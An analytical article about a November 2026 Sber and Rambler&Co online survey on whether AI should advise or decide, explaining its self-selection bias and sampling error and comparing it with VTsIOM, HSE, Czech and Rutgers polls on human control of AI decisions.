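# The November 2026 survey in which 80% of Russians said AI should advise, not decide

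## What the survey asked and what it found

In November 2026 Sber, Russia's largest bank, and the media company Rambler&Co released the results of a survey on artificial intelligence (AI). Of the respondents, 80% want AI to help in important matters, such as medicine or finance, but not to make decisions for people. Another 13% would give AI simple tasks and keep the complex ones for people. Only 2% accept AI deciding on its own, and only if its reliability has been verified. News outlets reported these as the views of Russians in general, but the respondents were visitors to Rambler&Co's websites who chose to take part, so the results are a weak guide to opinion in the whole country.

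The Russian state owns a majority of Sber (the brand name of Sberbank), a bank that also develops and sells AI systems. The two companies surveyed more than 2,000 internet users from 13 to 18 November 2026. The survey was titled "Neural networks and society: benefit, trust and skills", using the usual term for AI in Russian polls and news. The Nizhny Novgorod news site В городе N published the fullest account of the results, *80% россиян считают, что ИИ должен советовать человеку, а не решать* (2026), whose headline means "80% of Russians believe AI should advise a person, not decide".

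The results came out on 26 November, the opening day of AI Journey, Sber's annual AI conference in Moscow. Each of the three days had a theme, and the first day's was "Society", according to Актуальные комментарии's *Международная конференция по искусственному интеллекту AI Journey 2026* (2026). President Putin and President Tokayev of Kazakhstan came to the conference, the business daily Коммерсантъ (Kommersant) reported in *Путин и Токаев приехали на конференцию Сбербанка по искусственному интеллекту* (2026). So Sber, which sells AI, released a survey on AI and society on the morning when it had the most attention for that subject. This is a reason to look closely at exactly what respondents agreed to, though it does not make the numbers wrong.

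### Who should decide

The three published answers add up to 95%. Neither company has accounted for the other 5%, about 100 people in a sample of 2,000. Some may have answered "hard to say", an option that Russian polls commonly offer. Others may want no AI at all in medicine or finance, a view that none of the three published answers covers. The gap is too small to change the result. Even if all 100 wanted AI to decide, support for that would rise only from 2% to 7%.

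Adding the 80% and the 13% gives a total of 93% who would leave hard decisions to people. There is a good case for combining the two groups, because their answers hardly conflict. A person may well want AI to help a doctor with a diagnosis without deciding it, and also be content for AI to handle a trivial chore. If respondents could pick only one answer, people who held both opinions had to choose between them.

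The 93% total, however, combines an answer about *important* matters, from the larger group, with one about *complex* matters, from the smaller group. A decision can be important without being complex. Renewing a routine prescription is simple, but it matters a great deal to the patient. Approving a small loan may be simple too. The 13% might be willing to let AI make such decisions, whereas the 80% apparently would not. So the 93% figure holds for hard decisions, but 80% is the safer figure for easy decisions that are important.

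If respondents saw all the answers together, as is usual in an online survey, the 80% who said AI should advise could instead have chosen to let it decide once its reliability had been checked. About 40 people in 2,000 chose that answer. For most of the others, a successful check was apparently not enough to hand over the decision. The published results don't show how strict a check they had in mind or who would carry it out.

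### AI advice and automated decisions

The headline result depends on a distinction between AI advice and automated decisions. When an AI system advises, it proposes or explains something and a person decides. An automated decision takes effect without a person having made or approved it.

A program that examines chest scans and marks shadows that might be tumours is giving advice if a radiologist looks at the scan and considers the mark before signing a report. If the program classes a scan as healthy and the clinic sends the patient home without a doctor looking at the image, the program has made an automated decision.

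Lending works in the same way. A loan officer who reads a model's estimate of how likely an applicant is to repay before approving or refusing the loan is using AI as advice. If the loan is approved or refused on the model's score alone, the decision is automated. Sber already automates such decisions. Its chief executive, Herman Gref, said in February that AI accounts for 99.9% of the bank's decisions on individuals, Interfax (2026) reported.

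An AI is advising rather than deciding if a person approves the decision before it takes effect, however much of the thinking the AI has done. A radiologist who agrees with the program every time is still taking advice, at least formally. If a bank's program refuses a loan automatically, a right of appeal doesn't turn that decision into advice, because the refusal has already taken effect by the time the applicant complains.

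The 80% answer leaves unclear whose decision it concerns. In the Russian text, AI should help "a person" and not decide "for him". This wording fits a man choosing where to put his savings, who can listen to AI and then make up his own mind. It fits a loan application less well, because the bank makes that decision whether it uses an employee or a model. Respondents thinking of savings could have chosen this answer to protect their own freedom to choose, while those thinking of a loan could have chosen it because they want a human being to judge their case. The published figures do not separate these two wishes, and a bank would have to do quite different things to satisfy them.

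AI agents, programs that carry out tasks instead of only answering questions, make it harder to separate advice from decisions. Alexander Vedyakhin, first deputy chairman of Sberbank's management board, uses the phrase "controlled autonomy" for them in an interview reported in *Alexander Vedyakhin* (2026) by Альянс в сфере искусственного интеллекта, an industry association to which Sber belongs. The association described businesses as moving towards "fully delegating financially significant tasks to agents", and its exhibition stand in July included a platform on which agents from different companies negotiate directly with one another. If a manager sets the limits and the agent then settles the terms by itself, no person has approved those particular terms, so this is an automated decision by the definition above. A deal with a supplier is a financial matter, though very different from a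 diagnosis, and finance is one of the two examples in the answer that 80% chose.

### The other five questions

The remaining questions dealt with daily life, trust, benefits, useful functions and learning. The table gives the shares that В городе N published.

| Subject | Answers | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of AI on daily life in the next five years | Life will get harder, 43%; some everyday tasks will become more convenient, "more than a quarter"; more noticeable improvements, 13% | Over 81% |
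| What would raise trust in AI | Being able to turn to a live specialist at any moment, 37%; AI explaining the reasons for its answers, 25%; published results of independent checks, 24%; developers' openness about how models work and improve, 14% | 100% |
| Where AI will bring the most benefit | Science, 30%; medicine, 27%; cities and transport, 13%; the environment, 12%; cultural heritage, 10%; education, 8% | 100% |
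| Most wanted function | Automating routine tasks, 43%; analysing data and preparing reports, 24%; working with texts, 13%; making images, video and presentations, 10%; programming, 10% | 100% |
| Preferred way to learn about AI | Free online courses and video lessons, 32%; on one's own, 26%; programmes at work or a place of study, 19%; specialist conferences such as AI Journey, 12%; classes in libraries, public service centres or centres for older people, 11% | 100% |

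Four of these five sets of answers add up to exactly 100%, which suggests that each person could choose only one answer. Totals normally run well over 100% when people can choose several. The shares therefore show first choices rather than levels of support. For example, 25% chose explanations, but many of those who chose a live specialist may want explanations too.

Totals of 100% also leave practically no room for answers such as "none of these" or "don't know". Either the questionnaire did not offer them, or the companies removed them and recalculated the remaining percentages. This matters most for the question on learning, where the percentages cannot support the published claim that most participants are interested in improving their AI skills. Every published answer to that question is a way of learning, and together the answers account for every respondent, so there is no visible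 option for people who did not want to learn about AI.

The question about daily life produced the least favorable result for AI. Slightly more people expect life to get harder (43%) than expect a modest or larger improvement (a little over 38% combined). The remaining respondents, up to 19%, presumably expect no change or could not say. Sber deserves credit for releasing this figure. Unfortunately, the published results don't show what people fear will become harder, which matters because lost jobs, fraud and trouble reaching a human employee would each call for a different response.

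The share who most want AI to automate routine tasks is also 43%. These need not be the same people, and the companies have published no breakdown showing how far the groups overlap. But the answers on functions cover all respondents, so it seems that even people who expect AI to make life harder named something they would like it to do for them, unless they skipped that question.

The answers on trust bear most directly on who should decide. The most popular answer, chosen by 37%, was having a live specialist within reach at any moment. This is a weaker demand than limiting AI to advice, which 80% favored, because a bank could meet it by refusing loans automatically and providing a telephone line to a human. Another 24% said published independent checks would do the most to raise their trust in AI, yet only 2% would let a checked AI decide alone, so people can evidently trust a system more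 without wanting it to make the final decision.

Medicine ranked second among the fields where respondents expect the most benefit from AI. The 27% who chose it expect AI to help make diagnoses faster and more accurate, which is consistent with wanting AI to help but not decide. Finance, which is Sber's own business and the other example in the headline question, is not among the published fields. The published results therefore don't show whether people expect AI to help them much with money, although most don't want it to make financial decisions.

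### The wording and the year before

All of these results reached the public through news outlets. The earliest report found, from the business news agency Prime, appeared at 7:57 a.m. ПРАЙМ's *Опрос показал, сколько россиян считают, что ИИ должен давать советы* (2026) credited the figures to specialists at Sberbank and Rambler&Co. The technology site CNews' *80% россиян считают, что ИИ должен советовать человеку, а не решать* (2026) noted that its text came from Sberbank's representatives. Both printed much the same sentences as В городе N, including the same grammatical mistake. In the 13% answer, the Russian nouns for "neural networks" and "intelligence" stand side by side where only one belongs, apparently because an editor replaced "artificial intelligence" with "neural networks" and forgot to delete the last word. The outlets were clearly working from one text, so their reports do not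 count as separate confirmations of the results.

Searches up to early December 2026 found no release on either company's website and no copy of the questionnaire, so the exact wording of the questions and the order of the answers are unknown. The wording matters because the published text is inconsistent. The headline describes AI as *advising*, while the sentence with the 80% figure describes it as *helping*, which is broader. An AI that fills in a tax return, for example, is helping without giving advice. If respondents saw the word "help", the 80% includes people who would let AI do some of the work as long as a person makes the decision.

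The same two companies ran an earlier survey on Rambler&Co's platforms from 23 to 30 October 2025, also ahead of AI Journey. It drew 130,000 internet users, roughly 65 times as many as in 2026. In that survey, 75% said they treat AI's recommendations as advice that can sometimes be wrong, according to TASS's *One in four Russians use AI in daily life* (2025). Of those, 28% were willing to delegate "algorithmic tasks" to AI, which would be 21% of all respondents if TASS's "of those" is exact.

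The 75% in 2025 and the 80% in 2026 don't show that Russians have grown more cautious, because the two questions differ too much. In 2025 people described how they themselves treat what AI tells them, and in 2026 they gave an opinion on what AI ought to be allowed to do. A person can follow AI's suggestions almost without thinking and still be firmly against letting it decide.

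## What a poll of website visitors can show

The Sber poll was opt-in, meaning it was answered by anyone who came across it and chose to take part, but Prime attributed the 80% to "residents of Russia".

A pollster who wants to describe a whole country normally uses a probability sample. She starts from a list that covers nearly everybody, such as all the telephone numbers in use, and draws from it at random, so that each person has a known chance of being called. People with no interest in AI are as likely to be called as people who think about it every day. In *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, the Harvard statistician Xiao-Li Meng (2018) compares random selection to stirring a pot of soup. If the soup is stirred well, one spoonful is enough to judge it, however big the pot is.

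Telephone polls are also partly self-selected, because many of the people drawn for the sample refuse or never pick up. But the pollster knows how many people she failed to reach and can try them again. The Sber poll relied entirely on visitors who chose to respond, and neither company has said how many saw the survey and ignored it.

### Who is missing

People without internet access could not take part. They are probably the smallest of the missing groups, since the marketing agency Russia-Promo puts internet use in Russia above 90%. Even if a tenth of Russians were offline and none of them agreed that AI should advise, not decide, the national figure would still be 72%, provided the poll represented everyone else accurately.

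Far more people are online but don't read Rambler&Co's sites, which include the news sites Lenta.ru and Gazeta.Ru, the Rambler portal, the sports site Championat and the car site Motor.ru. Standoff 365's *Rambler&Co*, the company's profile on a platform for security researchers, gives a monthly audience of more than 45.2 million, a 2023 figure from the audience-measurement firm Mediascope. Russia has about 144 million people, a number calculated from *Wielki rosyjski firewall* by the Warsaw think tank OSW, which equates the social network VK's 92.5 million monthly users with 64.3% of the population. If Rambler&Co's audience has stayed about the same size, it reaches roughly a third of Russians in a month, and the other two-thirds had almost no chance of seeing the survey.

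If 80% were exactly right for that third and nothing were known about the rest, the national share could be anywhere from 25% to 94%. Neither extreme is believable, because people who read other websites are surely not unanimous about AI. But that judgement comes from general knowledge of people, since the poll contains no information about the rest.

Visitors also chose whether to answer, and fewer than one in 20,000 of the monthly audience did. People enthusiastic about AI may have been more likely than most to respond, but so may people who fear it, and 43% of respondents expect AI to make life harder. It is therefore unclear whether the 80% is too high or too low.

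Pollsters often try to correct an unbalanced sample by weighting. If pensioners make up a tenth of the respondents but a fifth of the population, each pensioner's answer counts double. The fullest account of the Sber poll, in В городе N, mentions no weighting and gives no breakdown of respondents by age, sex or region. Weighting could have corrected the share of pensioners, but not any difference in opinion between pensioners who read Gazeta.ru and like online surveys and those who don't. Meng accepts that weighting often reduces the error but shows that very unequal weights add an error of their own.

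### The margin of error, and why it does not apply

For a random sample, the margin of error depends on the result and on the number of people asked. With 80% agreeing among 2,000 people, the calculation at 95% confidence is

1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 2,000) ≈ 0.018,

or about 1.8 percentage points either way. If a pollster drew many random samples of 2,000 from a country where 80% held the view, about 95 in every 100 samples would give a result between 78.2% and 81.8%.

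This margin-of-error calculation assumes that the sample differs from the country only by chance. In an opt-in poll, respondents also differ in their habits and interests, which the formula doesn't account for. В городе N's account correctly gives no margin of error, because "plus or minus 1.8 points" beside the 80% would suggest a precision that the poll doesn't have.

Meng's formula covers samples of any kind, random or not. It gives the difference between the sample's result and the true result in the population as a product of three numbers:

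error = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

Here f is the share of the population that answered, and σ (sigma) is the standard deviation, which measures how much opinion varies. For a yes-or-no opinion held by a share p of the population, σ equals √(p(1 − p)), which is 0.4 when p is 80%. Meng calls ρ (rho) the data defect correlation. It is the correlation, across the whole population, between holding the opinion and answering the poll. It is positive if people who hold the opinion were more likely than others to answer, and negative if they were less likely.

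The Sber poll had about 2,000 respondents. If about 115 million of Russia's 144 million people are adults, f is 0.0000174 and the middle term is about 240. A correlation of 0.001 gives an error of 0.001 × 240 × 0.4, or 9.6 points, more than five times the usual margin. The exact number of adults matters little, since using the whole population would raise the error only to 10.7 points.

Because σ depends on the population's true share, which is unknown, the equation has to be solved for that share. The share is 69% if the correlation is +0.001 and 88% if it is −0.001. The error can also be expressed as Meng's effective sample size, which is the size of a random sample that would be equally accurate on average. For the Sber poll with a correlation of 0.001, it is about 17 people.

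A correlation of 0.001 would be negligible in most research, but it is high for a poll that so few people out of so many answer, because the small share limits how large the correlation can be. If the true share holding the view is 80%, the correlation can reach at most about 0.002, and only if everyone who answers holds the view. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) explains that random sampling keeps the correlation to around one divided by the square root of the population, which is about 0.00009 for 115 million adults.

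In terms of response rates, a correlation of +0.001 would mean that about 2.0 in every 100,000 adults who hold the view answered the survey, compared with 1.1 in every 100,000 of the rest. Those who hold the view would have been 1.8 times as likely to answer, a large but plausible imbalance for a survey that people choose to take.

### How far similar polls have missed

Researchers can't calculate the correlation from the poll's data alone, because the data cover only people who took part. *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) makes this point about a global survey on COVID-19. Researchers can calculate the correlation only after an official count gives the true figure. Such counts exist for elections and vaccinations, but not for opinions about AI.

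Meng estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between supporting Donald Trump in the 2016 US presidential election and saying so to pollsters, using a large online survey that drew most of its respondents from opt-in panels. He then imagined a pool of polls covering 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people. With that correlation, the pool would be no more accurate than a random sample of 400. If true support for Trump were 50%, the pool would show 47.5%.

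Careful selection of respondents hasn't removed the problem. The survey that Meng studied invited a group that matched the make-up of the adult population. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) applies his formula to another matched poll, from the 2024 presidential election, and as its title indicates, the bias persisted. Rambler&Co reported no matching.

A larger sample doesn't help much either. *Big data, big problems* (2021) discusses a comparison of surveys on COVID-19 vaccination in the United States, in which two very large surveys were "far more confident, yet also far more biased" than a smaller, more traditional one. The same danger applies to the 2025 Sber and Rambler&Co survey, which had 130,000 participants, according to TASS. The usual formula would give its 75% result a margin of error of about a quarter of a percentage point. But if people with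 the majority view had again been 1.8 times as likely to answer as everyone else, the result would still have been more than ten points off. Meng sums up the paradox as "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves". The 2026 survey is a little less misleading in this respect, because the formula gives a wider margin for its 2,000 respondents.

### How lopsided the response would have to be

So the 80% could easily be off by ten points. The poll still has some value because its main result is so one-sided. The table shows what the true share would be for different imbalances in who answered.

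| Likelihood that people with the 80% view answered, compared with everyone else | True share with that view |
|---|---|
| Half as likely | 89% |
| Equally likely | 80% |
| 1.8 times as likely | 69% |
| Twice as likely | 67% |
| Four times as likely | 50% |

People who want AI to help without deciding made up 80% of respondents. They could be half the population or less only if they were at least four times as likely to answer the survey as everyone else. To be equal in number to people who would let a checked AI decide, who made up 2% of respondents, they would have to be 40 times as likely to answer as that group. There is no obvious reason why readers of Lenta.ru or Championat would differ that much in their willingness to answer surveys. If anything, keen users of AI would probably be well represented in an online survey about it.

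The imbalance in Meng's election example was mild by comparison. Trump's supporters were about 10% less likely to answer than other voters, and an imbalance of that size would move the 80% by less than two points. The Sber poll had weaker safeguards than the survey in that example, so its error may well be larger, but a factor of four is far more than 10%. VTsIOM, a state-owned polling organisation, got a similar figure of 82% in its own poll, which gives the result some support.

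Results with smaller margins are less reliable. On trust, for instance, explanations of AI's answers finished one point ahead of published independent checks, and almost any imbalance in who responded would be enough to reverse that order.

### What the answers left out

All this arithmetic assumes the recorded answers can be trusted. Meng says his formula holds only under that condition, and *Big data, big problems* objects that the framework leaves out every error that doesn't come from sampling. A leading question would give misleading results even if all 115 million adults answered it. Without the questionnaire, any criticism of the wording has to rely on the answers as the news outlets reported them.

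Only one of these answers lets AI decide, and only if someone has verified the system's reliability. None of them covers more limited permission, such as accepting an automated decision if it can be appealed or if the sum is small. Someone with that view would have had to choose between an answer that goes further than they want and one that doesn't go far enough. Some of these people probably ended up among the 13% who would give AI simple tasks. The 2% is therefore likely to be too low for the share who would accept *some* automated decisions in medicine or finance, though it may be about right for those who would accept them in general.

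The question also combines medicine and finance. Someone who is happy for a program to approve a credit card but wants a doctor to choose her treatment can give only one answer. She would probably answer with the more frightening case in mind, which for most people is the medical one. If many respondents did this, the 80% mainly measures caution about medicine, and the share who object to automated lending could be much lower. This is the question's most serious weakness for a bank, and Sber could have avoided it by asking about the two fields separately.

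"Important matters" is not defined either. Blocking a suspicious card payment is important to the cardholder, but it has to happen within seconds, so a person can't approve each case first. Respondents who pictured a heart operation were in effect answering a different question from those who pictured a blocked card.

The 80% answer is also easy to choose because it offers AI's help and keeps the person in charge, and the published answers mention no drawback, such as a higher fee or a longer wait. A harder question would be whether people would rather have a loan decision from a program in one minute or from an employee in three days. Some of the 80% would surely take the program, but it is impossible to estimate how many from this poll because it didn't test how strong their preference was.

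Agreement bias, the tendency to say yes to whatever statement a survey presents, is a lesser worry. It distorts results most when people can only agree or disagree, and respondents here apparently chose from several answers. The wording may still have had an effect. Deciding "for" a person sounds like taking something away from him, whereas "approve routine applications automatically" describes a similar arrangement without sounding threatening. Different wording could plausibly move many people from the 80% to the 13%, but raising the 2% to a majority would take much more.

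### Who paid for the poll and who owns the websites

Sber has a commercial interest in what the public thinks of AI. The Moscow Times' *Sberbank Reports Record $22Bln Profit in 2025* (2026) quoted Herman Gref, the bank's chief executive, calling the integration of AI "a key driver of our growth". Sber also sells to the state. According to a company profile from the technology conference CIPR, a government cloud with Sber's AI model, GigaChat, is under construction. Officials have also tried Sber's AI in pilot projects, according to the profile, including one for the president's televised call-in show.

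It is unclear which result would have suited Sber best. Public support for AI as a helper suits a company that sells AI assistants, but the 80% is awkward for a bank that automates nearly all its decisions on individual customers. Sber also released the unflattering 43%, and there is no sign that anyone altered the figures. The sponsor's influence is easier to see in the choice of questions and answer options.

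The question about learning is the clearest case. One answer gave Sber's own event, AI Journey, as its example of a specialist conference, so anyone who preferred a different conference had to pick the answer that named Sber's. This doesn't affect the 80% figure, but it suggests that the questionnaire served partly as publicity.

Earlier research by the two companies also led to headlines about "Russians". In July 2026 Rambler&Co asked internet users about AI in everyday tasks, and CNews' *Исследование Rambler&Co* (2026) reported that 89% of Russians had had good experiences with it. Later that month the weekly Аргументы и факты, in *Отношение к ИИ* (2026), covered a Sber laboratory's six-year study of attitudes under a headline that more than 80% of Russians support AI's development.

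Rambler&Co, named alongside Sber, is closely connected to it. Sber bought 46.5% of Rambler Group, the wider business, in August 2019. In 2020 it bought another 8.5% and then the remaining 45% from the businessman Alexander Mamut, as EWDN's *Sber completes full acquisition of online media and entertainment group Rambler* reported. Sber gave up several technology companies in 2022, including the streaming service Okko, which had come with the Rambler purchase. Interfax's *Sberbank exits Okko, Zvuk, Cloud Technologies, STC* does not name Rambler among them.

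The ownership of the news sites is less clear. State Media Monitor's *Rambler&Co* (2025), an entry updated in August 2026, states that Sber holds the wider group but that the registered media companies sit in a separate structure. In November 2020, the last date with full records, a company owned by Sergei Shishkin held just over 80% of the firm that runs the media, and a Sber-controlled company held just under 20%. The ownership was split this way because Russian law limits foreign ownership of media, and foreign investors then held over 40% of Sber's shares. State Media Monitor could not confirm that this arrangement still stands or establish who now controls editorial decisions. According to the last full records, the sponsor owned part of the company that runs the websites where it found its respondents, so Rambler&Co's involvement does not count as an outside check on the survey.

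## Other polls on who should decide, in Russia and abroad

VTsIOM got almost the same answer from Russians a few months before the Sber poll. Where life or health is at stake, 82% said AI should only offer options and a person should make the final decision, as the technology site iXBT.com (2026) reported on 27 July.

VTsIOM has much better ways of finding respondents. In the summer of 2025 it was using two methods, described in VCIOM (2025), which uses the organisation's own English spelling of its name. One is a telephone poll of 1,600 adults, with numbers drawn at random from a complete list of those in use in Russia. The other is an online poll of a panel recruited during random calls to mobile phones. Nobody gets into either sample by happening to visit a website. If the July poll followed the usual telephone procedure, the 82% has a margin of error of about two points. The two pollsters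 are connected, because the Russian state owns VTsIOM and most of Sber, but VTsIOM has no AI systems to sell.

Of the polls discussed here, this one comes closest to the Sber poll's question. It leaves out finance, though, and "offering options" is a narrower role than "helping", the word in the Sber poll's published answer. The 82% therefore chose a stricter limit on AI than the 80% did, at least in the wording reported in the news.

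### Medicine

VTsIOM's poll also suggests a reason for this caution. In its *Этика искусственного интеллекта* ("The ethics of artificial intelligence", 2026), VTsIOM reports that only 6% of Russians think AI can now make decisions that meet ethical and moral standards, and 33% think it never will. Oleg Mavrin, an expert at VTsIOM, said in Российская газета's *Никакой морали* (2026) that eight in ten don't believe algorithms can act ethically. If his figure and the 33% come from the same question, nearly half of Russians think AI can't decide ethically yet but might learn to. These people could change their minds as the technology improves, but the 33% probably won't.

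Support for AI is much lower than 80% in polls that name a particular medical task. Sber's own neuroscience laboratory surveyed about 1,000 people in 2019, and again in 2022 and 2025. Respondents were aged 18 to 55, lived in cities of more than 100,000 people, were active smartphone and internet users, and did not work in IT. In 2025, 35% accepted AI in medicine, but only 16% approved of it in diagnosis and 10% in surgery, according to В городе N's *Лаборатория нейронаук Сбера* (2026). This group is younger and more used to technology than the country as a whole, so the national figures are unlikely to be higher.

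Only 16% approve of AI in diagnosis, which seems odd when 80% want it to help in matters such as medicine. Most likely, people in the laboratory's survey pictured a machine replacing the doctor. В городе N presented the 16% and the 10% as signs of how few people would let AI make medical decisions. If so, the 16% should be compared with the 2% in the Sber poll who would let a checked AI decide, and it looks rather high.

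An earlier VTsIOM poll repeated a question from the Pew Research Center, an American polling institute, about a doctor who relies on AI to diagnose illness and recommend treatment. Among Russians, 49% would feel uncomfortable with this and 40% comfortable, according to bizon.ru. Among Americans, the figures were 60% and 39%. The doctor still treats the patient in this scenario, which is roughly the arrangement that 80% chose in the Sber poll, yet about half of Russians would be uncomfortable with it.

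The word "relies" may have put some people off, because it suggests a doctor who follows the program without thinking. But the answers needn't contradict each other, since a patient can believe that AI should at most advise doctors and still prefer a doctor who does without it. The 80% would then show the limit people want on AI's role, rather than how many of them want its advice.

### Money

VTsIOM's poll on personal finance supports this interpretation. The poll asked 1,301 adults on 25 and 26 August 2026 what they would use AI for, and the results appeared on 24 November, two days before Sber's. The table lists the tasks that the state news site Вести (2026) reported.

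| Task | Share who would use AI for it |
|---|---|
| Explaining financial terms and documents | 44% |
| A second opinion on financial decisions | 36% |
| Explaining economic events | 31% |
| Choosing bank products | 23% |
| Planning savings | 19% |
| Keeping track of income and spending | 16% |
| Regular payments, such as bills and transfers to savings | 15% |
| Repaying debts and planning pension savings | 11% |
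| Important decisions, such as buying or renting a home, repaying a loan early or investing | 9% |

The shares add up to more than 200%, so people could evidently choose several tasks, and each figure shows how many are willing.

The 9% is hard to interpret because Вести says in its headline that these people would *entrust* important financial decisions to AI, but in the article that they would *turn to* AI when making them. Someone who asks a chatbot about a mortgage and then decides for herself is only taking advice. If the article is right, 9% want AI's advice on important financial decisions, compared with 80% in the Sber poll who want AI to help in important matters such as finance.

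The second opinion, at 36%, is probably the fairer comparison, since it describes AI advice almost exactly, but that is still less than half of 80%. The gap comes mostly from the questions. Sber and Rambler&Co asked what AI should do for people in general, while VTsIOM asked what respondents would use it for themselves. A pensioner who would never discuss her savings with a chatbot can answer "help, but not decide" to the first question and choose nothing for the second.

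More people would let AI handle regular payments (15%) than would involve it in an important decision (9%). A program that pays the electricity bill acts more independently than one that comments on a house purchase, so people seem to care about the size of the decision as well as who makes it. The 13% in the Sber poll made a similar distinction between simple and complex tasks.

VTsIOM's analysts also sorted the respondents into groups, according to ПРАЙМ's *Более 40% россиян не готовы передавать ИИ финансовые функции, показал опрос* (2026). The largest group, at 45%, would hand over no financial function to AI. Another 22% want AI mainly for explanations and a second opinion, 15% for budgeting and savings, 8% for checking decisions and recommendations, and 7% for wider consultation. Only 4% were broadly willing to delegate, even to the point of handing over certain powers completely. The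 nearest equivalent group in the Sber poll was also small, at 2%.

Young people and regular users were more willing to turn to AI for important financial decisions. The share was 17% among people aged 18 to 29, 14% among those who rate their own financial knowledge highly, and 21% each among experienced AI users and people who pay for a subscription. A single poll can't show whether experience with AI makes people trust it more or whether people who already trust it are more likely to use it.

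Many Russians think they don't need the help, since 67% believe they manage their money better than a neural network would. And while 54% would give AI extra personal details in return for more accurate recommendations, only 15% would disclose their account transactions. This limits how good the advice can be, because a program without data on a customer's income and spending will struggle to tell him whether he can afford to repay a loan early.

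People seem only slightly more relaxed about AI in banking than in medicine, which suggests that the Sber poll's 80% didn't mainly reflect caution about medicine. In Sber's own laboratory study, 38% had no objection to AI in banking, hardly more than the 35% who accepted it in medicine. VTsIOM's poll, which was only about money, also found very few people willing to hand over control. Neither covered banks that approve or refuse loans automatically, where the two fields might differ most.

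### Running a city or a country

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out, researchers at Moscow's Higher School of Economics (HSE) surveyed 2,007 adults in 43 regions. They asked whether a person or an AI system should make the final decision on civil matters in the future, giving public-service and tax websites and the automatic grading of students as examples. Most respondents (85%) said a person should. Young people and those with high incomes leaned more towards AI.

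HSE's question, like the Sber poll's, was about the final decision, but respondents had to choose between a person and a machine and could not say that AI should help. The examples were also less serious than an operation or an investment. A taxpayer can usually get a wrong tax bill corrected, for instance. The 85% is striking because one might expect people to accept automation more readily in such matters than in medicine.

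A November 2026 poll by the film site Kino Mail and the streaming service Start went further by setting aside doubts about AI's ability, which makes it useful despite its limits. Of almost 6,000 respondents, 77% would not let AI run a city *even if it did the job better than a human*, according to Life.ru's *Пользуются, но не доверяют* ("They use it but don't trust it", 2026). This was a website poll like Sber's, so the exact figure deserves little confidence, and running a city is very different from diagnosing a patient.

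In the same poll, 52% accepted that AI could make a more objective decision than a human in some disputes. Since 77% and 52% add up to 129%, at least 29% of respondents must think AI could sometimes decide more objectively than a person and still not want it in charge. Mavrin's explanation, that neural networks can't take responsibility for the consequences of their decisions, may apply to them. Residents can vote out a bad mayor or take him to court, but it isn't clear what they could do about a bad algorithm.

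The Kino Mail poll also reported what Russians would refuse to entrust to AI. The four published answers were the choice of a partner (25%), important life decisions (24%), health (21%) and personal finances (18%). These add up to 88%, so respondents probably had to name the one thing they would be *least* willing to hand over. If so, someone who chose the partner could not add that she didn't want AI to manage her health either. The low figures for health and finances therefore wouldn't mean that about four in five Russians are happy for AI to decide such things, which would be the reverse of what Sber found.

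Mavrin also argued that most people want a human as the last resort where mistakes would do the most harm. Czech data suggest that this is only part of the explanation. In late March and early April 2026, CVVM, the polling centre of the Czech Academy of Sciences' Institute of Sociology, asked people where AI might be used and how independently it should work there. Few Czechs wanted to exclude AI altogether from warning of extreme weather (8%), developing new medicines (14%) or identifying criminal suspects (16%), according to CVVM's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), although a mistake in any of these can kill someone or send an innocent person to prison. Yet 49% wanted no AI in choosing a partner on a dating app, where a mistake usually does little harm, and 51% wanted none in matters of faith.

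People also seem to object to AI when the right answer depends on values or personal feelings. Technical work on a storm forecast is different because people agree on what makes a forecast good. Medicine and finance involve both kinds of decision, and the Sber poll covered both kinds with a single question. For example, whether a shadow on a scan is a tumour is a technical matter, but whether an 85-year-old should have an operation depends on what she wants from her remaining years.

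General fear of AI may add to the reluctance to let it make decisions. In an online poll of 1,800 Russian adults by the science site Naked Science, conducted from 3 to 6 November 2026, 60% said it is reasonable to worry about humans losing control of AI, according to Lenta.ru's *В России испугались потери контроля над искусственным интеллектом* (2026). The share rose from 49% of people under 30 to 68% of those over 60. The poll was not about who should approve a loan, but someone who expects humans to lose control of AI has an obvious reason to keep a person in charge.

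### When people can reject AI altogether

Other polls show how much difference it makes to offer "no AI at all", which is missing from the Sber poll's published answers.

In October 2026 the social network Odnoklassniki and the science site Nauka Mail polled more than 2,700 people on Nauka Mail about AI in private messages, photographs and greetings. The most popular answer, chosen by 47%, was that a person should write personal messages without any AI. AI for correcting or improving a message was acceptable to 34%, while 10% accept a message written by AI if the sender checks it first, and less than 1% accept fully automatic replies. Lenta.ru's *Россияне оценили уровень доверия к ИИ* (2026) summed up the result much as the news outlets later summed up Sber's survey, saying that Russians see AI mainly as a helper under human control. That doesn't match the numbers very well, because slightly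 more people chose no AI than the 44% who accept it as a helper.

Americans' answers followed a similar pattern on much weightier decisions. Researchers at Rutgers University in New Jersey and a colleague at Northeastern University surveyed 5,154 US adults online between 5 July and 1 August 2026 about decisions on who gets a job, a loan, a college place, parole or earlier medical treatment. Fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision without supervision, according to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*. Between 45% and 54%, depending on the decision, want no AI involved at all.

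The Rutgers sample was not random either. The researchers set quotas for gender, age, race, ethnicity and region, and weighted the answers by these and other characteristics, including education and internet use. This is more careful than anything Sber or Rambler&Co reported. The question is also close to Sber's in subject, since it covers a financial matter, loans, and a medical one, medical priority. It is more precise, because the researchers asked separately about each decision and each is one that an institution makes about a person, so respondents could not take it to mean decisions about their own savings.

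The table compares polls whose answers fall roughly into the same three groups. For VTsIOM's poll on money, the middle column combines people who want explanations, checks or consultation and leaves out the 15% who would use AI for budgeting.

| Poll and subject | AI decides alone | AI helps or advises | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sber poll, important matters | 2% | 80% | No such answer published |
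| VTsIOM, own money | 4% | 37% | 45% |
| Odnoklassniki and Nauka Mail, private messages | Under 1% | 44% | 47% |
| Rutgers, hiring | Under 10% | 34% | 45–54% |
| Rutgers, parole | Under 10% | 26% | 45–54% |

The columns don't match perfectly. VTsIOM's analysts formed their groups from respondents' answers, and someone who wouldn't hand any financial function to AI might still read an explanation written by AI. The three kinds of answer also don't cover everyone in the Rutgers poll. On parole, more than a tenth of Americans gave some other reply, perhaps that AI could decide under supervision.

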